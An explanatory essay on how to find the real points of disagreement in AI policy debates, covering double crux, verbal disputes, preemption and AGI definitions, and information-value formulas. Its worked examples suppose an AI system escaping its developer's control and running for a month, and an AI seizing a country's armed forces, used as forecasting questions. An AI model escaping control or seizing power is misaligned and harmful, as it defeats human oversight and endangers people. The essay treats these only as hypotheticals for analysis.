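# Finding the real points of disagreement in public disputes over AI policy

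## What separates a real disagreement from a quarrel over words?

AI policy is the set of laws, official rules and company commitments that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. People argue over most of it publicly in hearings, open letters, podcasts and think-tank papers. Should companies pause before they train stronger models? Should a developer pay when someone else uses its model to do harm? Should it release the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download and run the model? AI companies, consumer groups, legislators and the researchers who fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI have all taken sides on these questions.

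People in public disputes over AI policy appear to contradict each other on nearly every point. Much of this is shallow, because two speakers are using one word in different senses or somebody is trying to please an audience. Usually, though, they also really disagree about how the world works, where it is heading or what matters in it. That disagreement can be quite small compared with the headline quarrel.

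### Cruxes and loud points

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change, or markedly weaken, their conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs reasoning workshops, teaches people to look for cruxes. Sabien's *Double Crux*, in the organisation's handbook, gives the example of someone who wants school dress codes because they cut distraction and soften class differences between pupils. If that person saw clear evidence that dress codes do neither, they may well drop the idea, or notice that they had another reason all along. *Crux*, a reference entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades, and who would work on something else if they stopped expecting it.

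People who argue to win have a motive to hide their cruxes. They might, as Sabien puts it, bury the true one in a list of eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time on the other ten. But in AI policy, a loudly argued point can be irrelevant to the real disagreement even when no one is hiding anything.

One example is the dispute over how soon AI will match or overtake people. In April 2025, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described AI that automates AI research and then advances rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published the same month, described gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. That November, people from both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that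 can do virtually everything top humans can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all of them wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check the systems, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. Their disagreement over timelines doesn't determine whether they support those laws, though it might well determine whether they would support a halt to AI development.

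People often warn that China is a dangerous rival in AI, but the warning doesn't show which policy they want, because it is used to support opposing ones. A contributor to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, cites competition with China as a reason for Congress to override state AI laws. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and secrets, since otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development.

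### Five kinds of premise

The type of claim a crux makes determines what could settle it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts premises into five types and counts them in debates about AI risk. All five appear in the American dispute over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In 2025, Congress fought over a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI.

| Type of premise | Example from the preemption fight | What could settle it |
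|---|---|---|
| Current fact | How many state laws now in force bind the companies that build or deploy AI? | Data |
| Forecast | How many of the pending bills will become law? | Waiting |
| Cause | Do differing state rules slow AI companies down enough to matter? | Research and tests |
| Definition | Does a bill that only sets up a task force count as AI regulation? | Agreed wording |
| Value | How much lost innovation is a given gain in safety worth? | Bargaining |

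The loudest argument in this fight was over the number of state AI bills. Supporters of preemption, including the Lawfare contributor, pointed to about 1,000 pending bills. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) replied with a tracker that lists only generally applicable bills that cover private companies. It listed 56, six of which had passed. Steven Adler, in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, thought that no more than about 40 proposals a year matter for the development of the most advanced models. These figures don't conflict, because they count different things. Once a reader knows what each one counts, the only question left is which count matters.

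The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reviewed 276 enacted state laws and found rules specific to developers or deployers in 33 of them, passed in 12 states. It added that this need not count against a federal standard, so the number was not the crux of its argument either. Adler came closer to a crux when he asked critics to show where the state laws would contradict each other. That is a causal question about what happens to a company that must obey several statutes at once, and researchers could study it.

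Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but often too late to help in choosing a policy. A legislature that waits to see what happens has already chosen one of the proposed policies, which is to not act yet.

With values, more information may not help at all. A calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an unusually clean case. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence, if all went well, would stretch this to about 1,400 by ending ageing. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy whenever

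(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below roughly 97%. At a risk of one in ten, the expected remaining life is 1,260 years with a launch and 40 without. Bostrom reaches this by counting only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, so extinction costs enormously more, and Bostrom's own earlier work found that on such a view even very long delays can be worth it if they lower the risk. Two people could agree on the one-in-ten figure and give opposite advice.

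Not every quarrel over that paper may be about ethics, though. The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked it in a post called *Full speed ahead* and described its acceleration of AI as abhorrent in present circumstances. But Häggström, who is 58, also worries in the post about not living to 65. A person-affecting view counts a person's own survival, so part of the disagreement between the two men may be over a forecast.

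Trust in institutions also shapes these arguments. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) objects to more than 800 new state bills largely because, it argues, legislators have had little chance to understand the technology's market failures or study what regulation would cost. Trust doesn't need a sixth row in the table, because it breaks down into facts about what officials know, forecasts of how they would use a power, and values about who should hold it. But an analyst who asks only about the technology will miss it. Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still want different laws because one of them expects the regulator to do its job badly.

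People can also want the same thing for different reasons. Everyone who signed the Asterisk essay supports research on alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. The *AI 2027* team considers it essential because they expect other means of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other means will help to manage the effects of AI. The two sides may disagree once they have to divide a budget between alignment research and other means of control.

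### Banning the word

A dispute is verbal if it disappears once the parties stop using a word in different senses. The philosopher David Chalmers borrows the classic case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets from its front to its back. They agree about who moved where, so once they say which sense of "go round" they mean, they have nothing left to argue about.

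Asking for definitions is the obvious remedy, but people are often bad at defining their own words. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a test that can do without them:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute. Roughly, if they came to agree on the new sentence, they would agree on the old one too.
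3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute has substance. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

One way to tell a real disagreement from a quarrel over words is to stop using the disputed word and see whether people still disagree. People who argue over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree about whether he used a knife, but it is hard to find anything left to dispute about Pluto once the word "planet" is gone.

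People who disagree about whether "AGI will arrive by 2030" may mean different things by AGI, or artificial general intelligence, because the term has no agreed definition. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) lists four incompatible ones: OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, François Chollet by efficiency of learning, Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic by how much AI speeds up research. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI was here. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions and is still missing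 by others.

Whether people would still disagree about AGI's arrival without using the term "AGI" depends on who is arguing. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came with large language models because the range of things one could ask of them became open-ended. Musser also quotes the researcher Joscha Bach, who holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet. Without the term, it is not obvious that they disagree. Bach could accept that the range is open-ended, and Agüera y Arcas could accept that the models need enormous amounts of data. If they do, their dispute over whether AGI has arrived is about what to call these models.

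By contrast, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree without using the word in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They differ on how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil identifies the causal claim behind this forecast, which is that better AIs could speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips and data, so that each improvement hastens the next through many rounds. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin.

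The new sentence doesn't fully match the original. If the two men agreed that such systems were coming before 2029, they would surely agree on AGI by 2030. But they could agree that none were coming and still argue about AGI, because a weaker system might qualify. Chalmers allows for this, since the new sentence has to capture only part of the old dispute, and most real disputes are only partly verbal.

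For "what is X?" questions, Chalmers has a quicker version, the subscript gambit, which replaces the disputed word with two labelled ones. It works well for disputes over test scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments under the standard set-up, and 99.9% under one that let it keep its hidden reasoning from step to step. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, accepts both scores as real and treats the lower one as closer to a measure of the model alone and the higher one as a measure of a whole engineered system. If we call the two things being measured Astra₁ and Astra₂, there is no longer a dispute about which score is the true one.

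Banning the disputed word to test whether a disagreement is real can mislead. If a language has no moral word except "good", banning it leaves people unable to state a moral disagreement they still have. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and it is a reason for care with words like "fair" and "safe". Verbal questions can also have practical consequences, because laws and contracts depend on words. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a clause that the arrival of AGI would trigger, so what counted as "AGI" had financial consequences. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the clause. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that to correctly diagnose a dispute as merely verbal is to declare it over, which makes "this is just semantics" a tempting thing to say when losing an argument.

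### The rest of the noise

Verbal disputes are one kind of rhetorical conflict, along with slogans, attacks on motives, and objections to things nobody proposed. An analyst has to look past this rhetoric to find the real disagreement, without dismissing all of it.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI all day, because the reader did and was seeing nothing of the kind. The question was a jab at Patel, but it also described what the reader saw at work, which would be evidence against his prediction if most workplaces were similar. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered the point about work too, and agreed that the models' weak ability to learn limits what they can do there.

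Slogans leave out the premises behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replied that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Both could logically be true, because the title summarizes a forecast about AI that escapes control and the reply summarizes a fact about ageing. The strength of the reply depends on whose deaths one counts.

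Some disputes are over things nobody proposed. Patel opened the debate with Erdil by describing Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected this, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Rebutting the first claim does not rebut the second. The word "pause" can lead to the same mistake because it has been used for several different proposals.

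### What the analyst wants to know

How deeply to examine a disagreement depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to reconcile the parties has to find the cruxes of those particular people, and needs their help to do it. Sabien asks only that both sides accept the same if-then statements, not that they fully agree. For instance, both might accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't.

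Informing onlookers is a separate goal, and it doesn't require the parties to change their positions or even take part. Koçak and colleagues argue that a map of the premises can help members of the public who have not yet made up their minds. For these readers, a clash of values is worth reporting because they can decide which side they are on.

That clash is less useful to an analyst choosing what to research. They need a question that is still open, that somebody could answer before the decision is due, and whose answer would change what people recommend. For example, the Asterisk essay ends by calling for measurements that would show, before either of its two futures arrives, which one is coming. Its authors were already working on these measurements together.

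## How does double crux work, and what does it need from the people involved?

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree to find a claim that would change both their minds. Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed it for their workshops. CFAR published the first full account in 2016, an essay in which Sabien warned that the instructors were still changing how they ran it.

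In most arguments, each side guesses what the other's opinion rests on and attacks that. Sabien wants both people to say what their own opinion rests on, since each knows this far better than the opponent does. Suppose they disagree about a claim A. They look for another claim, B, with three properties:

- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false.
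- The person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

Sabien counts agreement on if-then statements as success, and two people who find such a claim have reached it. They can then stop arguing about A and look for evidence on B.

### A licence for AI developers

Suppose Ruth thinks that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, should need a government licence, and Karim thinks they shouldn't.

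Sabien recommends arguing about actions and particular cases, because people find it easier to examine their reasons for a specific decision than for a general attitude to regulation. Ruth, for example, has a handful of giant companies in mind, while Karim is picturing a start-up that adapts someone else's model and then waits a year for a permit. They agree to discuss a specific bill that would require a federal agency to test any model that cost more than $500 million to train before the company sells access to it. The agency could refuse permission. Karim stops worrying about start-ups, which resolves part of the dispute, but they still disagree about whether to pass the bill.

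Ruth and Karim each **list their cruxes**, the things that would change their mind. They do this separately and in writing, because if they did it aloud, one might just react to the other's list. Ruth writes that she would drop the bill if it wrecked competition, or if the agency's tests found nothing that the companies' own tests had missed. Karim writes that he would support the bill if it left competition intact, or if the agency caught serious dangers that the companies had overlooked.

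Karim and Ruth then look for a crux they share. Competition looks like a double crux because it is on both lists and they disagree about it. Karim expects the bill to drive all but two or three companies away from the frontier. Ruth expects it to make little difference, because a company that can spend $500 million on training can afford a test.

Ruth and Karim then check whether the claim is a crux for each of them. Sabien tells both people to imagine the claim settled one way and then the other, and to notice any reluctance to draw the conclusion. Ruth imagines solid proof that only three companies would remain. She would regret that, but she would still vote for the bill. Karim imagines as many companies competing five years after the bill passes as there are now, and he would still vote against it. Competition matters to both of them, but it doesn't decide how either would vote. When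 Ruth asks Karim why he would still vote no, he says he doubts that officials could tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

This kind of false start happens in practice. In a comment on Sabien's essay, a reader who tried the method at a Chicago meetup described a conversation about whether hospitals should freeze the dead by default in the hope of reviving them later. The reader came to agree on every factual question that the disagreement had seemed to depend on, but still had doubts. Language models are also poor at naming their cruxes in advance. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models which questions their forecasts of basketball games and news events would depend on, then compared the answers with the questions on which repeated forecasts differed. The two lists overlapped less than they did when shuffled at random. People may be better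 at this, but the check takes a few minutes and it revealed a mistake that both Ruth and Karim had made.

Ruth and Karim then try the other item on their lists, whether the agency would catch serious dangers that the companies miss. Ruth thinks it would, because companies in a race have a motive to test lightly. Karim thinks it wouldn't, because the companies employ the better engineers. Ruth imagines ten years of official tests that turn up nothing new, and admits that the permits would have been a waste. Karim imagines the agency stopping a model that would have helped someone make a nerve agent, after the company had cleared it. He says he would accept permits in that case, then hesitates, because he wouldn't accept them if every test took a year. They add a ninety-day limit to the claim, and his reluctance disappears. Both now agree that the bill is worth passing if the agency could catch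 such dangers within ninety days, and not otherwise.

Karim and Ruth can't check what an agency that doesn't exist would catch, so they look for a crux beneath this one. They arrive at the claim that a team of outside testers with full access would find serious dangers in existing models that companies have already cleared. Karim insists that the testers be people a government could afford to hire, and Ruth agrees. Somebody could run this test on a few models before Congress creates any agency. Neither of them has changed their mind about licences, but they have agreed on a test that should change one of their minds.

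### When no single claim decides

Each of the two had a claim on which their whole opinion depended. In 2017, critics on the forum LessWrong, where Sabien's essay also appeared, objected that this is unusual. They argued that thoughtful people mostly hold a view on a hard question for many reasons, and would keep it if they lost any one of them.

Someone can be confident in a view even if no single piece of evidence is a crux for them. Suppose Ruth starts at even odds on whether the bill would do more good than harm. She then finds five independent pieces of evidence that it would, and thinks each one doubles the odds. This brings her to 32 to 1, or 97% confidence. If one piece then turns out to be worthless, her odds fall to 16 to 1, or 94%. That drop is too small to change her mind, so none of the five is a crux for her.

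Karim might accept that all five pieces are genuine and support Ruth's view, but think that each multiplies the odds by only 1.1. He would then end up at about 62%. They could go through the evidence line by line without finding any fact in dispute, because they differ only over how much each piece counts.

The critics also pointed out that a strict crux limits how confident someone can be. Suppose Ruth would abandon the bill if B were false. Then she can't consistently be surer of the bill than of B. Someone who is 90% sure of the bill but only 60% sure of B sees a 40% chance that B is false. If B were a crux for them, they would have to see at least a 40% chance that the bill is a mistake, and they see only 10%. So B isn't a crux for them, though it may be a strong consideration. People can check their own opinions this way by writing down the two numbers.

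Sabien's essay offers a partial reply, since it allows two people to use the method when they differ only in confidence, say 60% against 90%, and to look for cruxes of that difference. This works when the difference would change what somebody does. Suppose Karim would vote for the bill if he were 80% confident. He and Ruth can then ask what would make him that confident. If she convinces him that one of the five pieces is as strong as she thinks, he rises to about 75%, which isn't enough. If she convinces him about any two, he reaches 84% and changes his vote.

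But then no single claim is his crux. Sabien foresaw something like this too, and wrote that people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" should say so and continue in whatever way seems best. That is sensible advice, but a pair who follow it are no longer looking for a double crux. And the reply fails when no decision depends on the difference in confidence, because any evidence that shifts anyone's confidence at all would then count as a crux.

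The critics' arithmetic assumes that the five pieces are independent, and often they aren't. Ruth may have assumed all along that a government can hire competent examiners. If she stopped believing that, all five pieces might lose their force together. Eli Tyre, who has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, identifies the crux with this kind of "generating belief" in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*. A person may leave such a belief off the list because it seems too obvious to mention.

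For the remaining cases, Tyre sometimes uses another procedure, in which people write down every important consideration, check that the list is complete, and discuss the items one at a time. The facilitator has to be firm because almost everyone tries to jump between items, and the list has to be on paper so that people can see their other worries will be discussed. This procedure is close to what the critics recommended, and it suits policy questions better than a search for one decisive claim. Deciding which items deserve the time is the hard part, and forecasting researchers have since devised ways to quantify this.

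### What the two people need

Sabien says both people must be prepared to be wrong, assume the other is arguing in good faith, believe the question has a true answer, and be curious about what it is. Only one person needs to know the method. That person can ask what the other sees that they don't, and can volunteer what would change their own mind. Sabien admits that double crux is harder this way, because an angry opponent may well see a suggestion to discuss "underlying reasons" as a trap.

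The requirement that both people believe there is a true answer is awkward for policy questions. Ruth and Karim could agree on how many dangerous models the agency would stop and how many useful ones it would delay, and still disagree about whether the tradeoff was worth it. One commenter on *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, a 2017 essay by the LessWrong writer Raemon, had twice tried the method on a practical question and both times ended up discussing how to add together the welfare of different people. Another commenter thought this was a good outcome, since the pair had at least learned where they differed. It is a good outcome for an analyst who only wants to understand the dispute, but it is less useful to two people who have to make a decision soon.

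A member of CFAR's staff wrote below Sabien's essay that the method should work best in cases like two founders disagreeing about whether to concentrate on improving their product, or two housemates disagreeing about whether to have music at their dinner party. In these cases both people will act on the answer, much of the relevant information is in the other person's head, and neither has worked out their reasoning in detail. A dispute over AI licences is different, because much of the relevant information is in published research and the records of other regulators. One reader of Sabien's handbook chapter complained of this problem in a discussion they had taken part in, which they compared to people with no medical training judging whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. The participants looked for a crux among the things they already knew, when they would have done better to study the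 subject.

In an essay, Raemon tried to explain why double crux had hardly spread beyond the people around CFAR, who mostly learned it by word of mouth. Local groups that met to practise often couldn't find a suitable disagreement, because the members already thought alike, discovered within minutes that they had no firm opinion, or differed over moral intuitions too deep to shift in an evening. People online disagreed constantly but didn't trust each other enough to try the method. Raemon also compiled a very long list of the skills involved, such as noticing that one has become defensive and letting the other person change their mind without losing face, and remarked that the length of the list mattered more than its contents. Several commenters wanted to see a complete public example and couldn't find one.

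Reber and colleagues, who are mostly computer scientists and statisticians at the University of Chicago, take the term "crux" from Sabien and apply it to the reasoning of language models. Unlike double crux, their work doesn't need two people who trust each other.

### Has anyone tested it?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of double crux. Sabien wrote in the handbook that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and the evidence since then is thin.

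CFAR gave out a questionnaire at its workshops, where pairs had about 20 minutes to try the method with help from staff. Of 124 participants, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.6 among those who hadn't found one. Participants had chosen to attend a rationality workshop, so both ratings may be generous. If the small gap between them is reliable, most of what people liked about the conversation didn't depend on finding a double crux.

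At another workshop, the instructors taught double crux to half the group and talked to the other half about how arguments go wrong and what a good one looks like. The instructors judged that the people who had learned double crux were noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But nobody had pressed the other half to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, which could account for the result. Tyre estimates in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that about 60% of the method's power comes from being specific. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre also partly agrees with people who say the framework matters less than the habits around it, such as curiosity and repeating the other person's point back to them.

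A proper experiment would have to separate the search for a shared crux from these good habits. The LessWrong post *testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques*, written before the 2020 US election, contains a plan for one. Strangers who gave very different probabilities for the answer to a question would talk for at least half an hour. One group would get no instructions, another would get general advice about cooperating and asking questions, and a third would take a short course in double crux. Afterwards everyone would give new probabilities and earn more money the closer those were to the truth.

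The plan measures two outcomes separately: how far each pair's probabilities converged, and how far each person moved towards the right answer. The distinction matters because two people can easily talk each other into the same mistake. On the second measure, someone who goes from 20% to 50% on the correct answer has moved from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, a gain of two bits. The author hoped for at least 30 participants in each group, but no result seems to have followed. So there are decent reasons to make a disagreement specific before arguing about it, but the only evidence that looking for a shared crux adds much to that is the impressions of teachers and users.

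### Speaking for an organisation

Now suppose that Ruth represents a consumer group and Karim a trade association, and that they meet at a televised hearing on the bill.

Karim can still discover that competition isn't his crux, but he can't change his association's position on the spot, because its members adopted it and sent him to defend it. The association may not even have a crux. Some members might oppose licences because they fear delay, and others because they don't want officials handling their trade secrets, so no single finding would change all their minds. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares two sets of rules for a pair of AI advisers who start with opposite answers to a question. Under one set, neither adviser can concede, so the exchange always ends in disagreement. Under the other, both try to find the right answer, look for a crux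 after each exchange, and may switch sides. A spokesperson with a fixed mandate can't concede either, however open-minded they are in private.

Being honest about cruxes is also riskier in public. If Ruth says on camera that she would drop the bill if official tests found nothing new, her opponents know which study to commission. If she later drops it, they can call her inconsistent. A commenter on *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* compared this to politicians whose rivals accuse them of flip-flopping, and added that people can use one change of mind as evidence against everything else a person says. Raemon advises continuing heated public arguments in private and then publishing a short note that both people approve. Two organisations could do that, although each would still have to persuade its own members.

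The members may have reason to be unpersuaded. Another commenter had watched two people from the LessWrong community try double crux in front of an audience, and felt represented by neither, even when sympathising with one or the other. The pair could have changed each other's minds without addressing anything the commenter cared about. Two lobbyists who reach agreement over dinner may likewise find, when they report back, that they haven't addressed what their members care about.

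Hearings and written submissions also don't allow the follow-up question that showed competition was not Karim's crux. Ruth learned what his vote depended on because she could ask him why he would still oppose a bill that left competition intact. If his association had published its objections first, competition might well have headed the list, and readers could not have asked him that question. Legislators might then have added subsidies for new AI companies to win the association over, and found it just as opposed.

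## How can the weight of a crux be measured?

Few claims settle a policy question on their own. Most only shift someone's opinion, some much further than others. When the opinion is a forecast, such as the chance that AI will cause a disaster, people can put a number on the shift by saying how likely they think the disaster is now and how likely they would think it if they knew the answer to some smaller question.

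The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful to policymakers, has applied two measures of a crux's weight to arguments about AI. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to a crux to change their own belief. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's beliefs.

### What one person expects to learn

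Suppose Ruth, who wants AI developers to need a licence, sees a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people by 2050. She wonders how much she would learn from one smaller question: by 2030, will an AI system escape its developer's control and keep running for a month? Four numbers describe her opinion:

- *p* = 0.20 is her present probability of the disaster.
- *q* = 0.10 is her probability that the answer to the smaller question will be yes.
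- *p*₁ = 0.50 is the probability she would give the disaster after a yes.
- *p*₀ = 0.167 is the probability she would give it after a no.

She only has to supply the first three. By the law of total probability, her present belief must equal the average of her two possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

*p* = *q* *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) *p*₀

This fixes *p*₀ at 0.167 and also exposes mistakes. If Ruth had given the escape a 50% chance and disaster after an escape a 50% chance, that route alone would imply a 25% chance of disaster, more than the 20% she started with. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants to revise answers like these, and discarded only six of 647 sets because they were still inconsistent.

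The next step is to measure her uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability *x* is

*H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*).

Entropy is one bit when *x* is 0.5, as with a fair coin, and it falls to zero as *x* approaches certainty either way. VOI is Ruth's entropy now minus the entropy she expects to have once she knows the answer:

VOI = *H*(*p*) − *q* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)

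*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the formula to score questions that language models propose. Ruth's current entropy is 0.722 bits. A yes would raise it to 1 bit, because she would then be at 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty, and a no would lower it to 0.650 bits. So the VOI is 0.722 − 0.10 × 1 − 0.90 × 0.650, or about 0.037 bits.

Learning whether the disaster will happen would remove all 0.722 bits of Ruth's uncertainty, the most any question could remove. The escape question is worth about 5% of that maximum because she thinks the escape probably won't happen, and a no would lower her estimate of disaster by only about three points, while a yes would raise it from 20% to 50%.

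The percentage is more useful than the number of bits for comparing people whose starting probabilities are far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the second move is nearly nine times as large in bits. The first is larger only as a percentage of each person's maximum, at about 5% compared with 0.8%.

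### Red flags

A red flag is an event that would greatly alarm someone if it happened, however unlikely they think it is. Suppose Ruth's estimate would rise from 20% to 90% if an AI system seized control of a country's armed forces by 2030, but she thinks the chance of this is one in a thousand. The VOI is then about 0.0017 bits, or 0.2% of the maximum, which is less than a twentieth of the VOI of the escape question. It is this low because she will almost certainly learn that no such thing happened, which she already expected.

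Rosenberg and colleagues found a red flag of this kind among people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They asked about two AI disasters happening in quick succession, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing a billion dollars of damage, and the second ten times as bad. If both happened by 2030, the median sceptic's probability of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic saw only about a 0.2% chance of both disasters happening by then, so the question ranked low on VOI.

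Some other measures ignore how likely the event is. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the event would be if the disaster were coming with how probable it would be if it weren't. The military takeover has a ratio of 36 and the escape has a ratio of 4, the reverse of their order on VOI. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different purposes. The likelihood ratio is more useful for designing an alarm system, since even improbable events may need to set it off. VOI is better for choosing what to research this year, because it favors questions whose answers researchers can expect to learn from.

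### Narrowing the gap between two people

Karim, who opposes licences, puts the chance of the disaster at 1%, 19 percentage points below Ruth's estimate. Ruth could learn a lot from the answer to a question without narrowing the gap between their estimates.

This is bound to happen, on average, if they agree on how likely a yes is. Let *d* be Ruth's probability of the disaster minus Karim's, with *d*₁ the difference after a yes and *d*₀ the difference after a no. The law of total probability holds for each of them with the same *q*, so subtracting Karim's equation from Ruth's gives

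*d* = *q* *d*₁ + (1 − *q*) *d*₀.

If a yes would shrink the gap, a no must widen it enough to compensate, so the expected size of the gap can never be smaller than it is today. It equals today's gap if Ruth stays the more worried of the two whatever the answer is. If one answer would make Karim the more worried, *d* changes sign and the expected size is larger than today's gap.

Two people can therefore expect a question, such as whether an AI accident will kill at least 1,000 people by 2030, to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the answer is to be yes.

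| | Ruth | Karim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 40% | 5% | |
| Chance of the disaster, now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of the disaster, after an accident | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Chance of the disaster, after no accident | 10% | 0.3% | 9.7 points |

To calculate the expected gap, an analyst needs a single probability of the accident for the pair. The plain average of 40% and 5% is 22.5%, which gives an expected gap of 0.225 × 0.20 + 0.775 × 0.097, or about 0.12. Learning the answer to the question would therefore narrow the gap from 0.19 to about 0.12 on average, although an accident would widen it slightly, to 0.20.

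Each of them expects the gap to narrow because they expect the other's probability to move toward their own. Ruth thinks an accident is quite likely, so she expects Karim's probability to rise from 1% to about 6% on average. Karim thinks an accident is unlikely, so he expects hers to fall from 20% to about 11% on average. Neither expects their own probability to change on average.

The VOD that Rosenberg and colleagues use differs from this simple version in two ways. They average the odds instead of the probabilities, by taking the geometric mean. Ruth's odds of 2 to 3 and Karim's of 1 to 19 combine to a probability of about 16%, which brings the expected gap down to 0.11. They also don't measure disagreement in percentage points. They ask how much Ruth's forecast would gain in accuracy if she adopted Karim's belief and he were right, ask the same about Karim, and add the two gains. For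 beliefs *a* and *b* this comes to

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) + *b* log(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *b*) log((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

Each half of the sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *m* is the combined probability of a yes, and A and B are the two people, then

VOD = *D*(*p*ᴬ, *p*ᴮ) − *m* *D*(*p*₁ᴬ, *p*₁ᴮ) − (1 − *m*) *D*(*p*₀ᴬ, *p*₀ᴮ).

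By this measure, the accident question would remove about 45% of the disagreement between Ruth and Karim, compared with 40% if we use the same *m* and count percentage points. Here too, VOD can't be positive if both people give the same probability of a yes.

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. Divergent cruxes can arise when people would read the same news in opposite ways. If Congress passed strict AI laws, one person might feel safer, while another might conclude that AI had become frightening enough to force Congress to act. Similarly, the experts in a later study thought that a small AI disaster would make extinction more likely, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that it might also scare governments into taking the risk seriously.

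When someone says they would be more worried if Congress passed a law, an analyst can't assume they think the law would do harm. They may only think Congress is more likely to pass it when the danger is already greater.

### Finding questions that carry weight

The formulas can only rank questions that somebody has already thought of. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interviews with experts would produce better questions than those already popular on forecasting websites.

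The researchers held 24 interviews of about an hour each. They spoke to 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot, usually one for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The answers form a conditional tree, which branches on whether each event happens, and each path through it ends in a new probability of extinction. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions, most of which had exact rules for deciding the answer.

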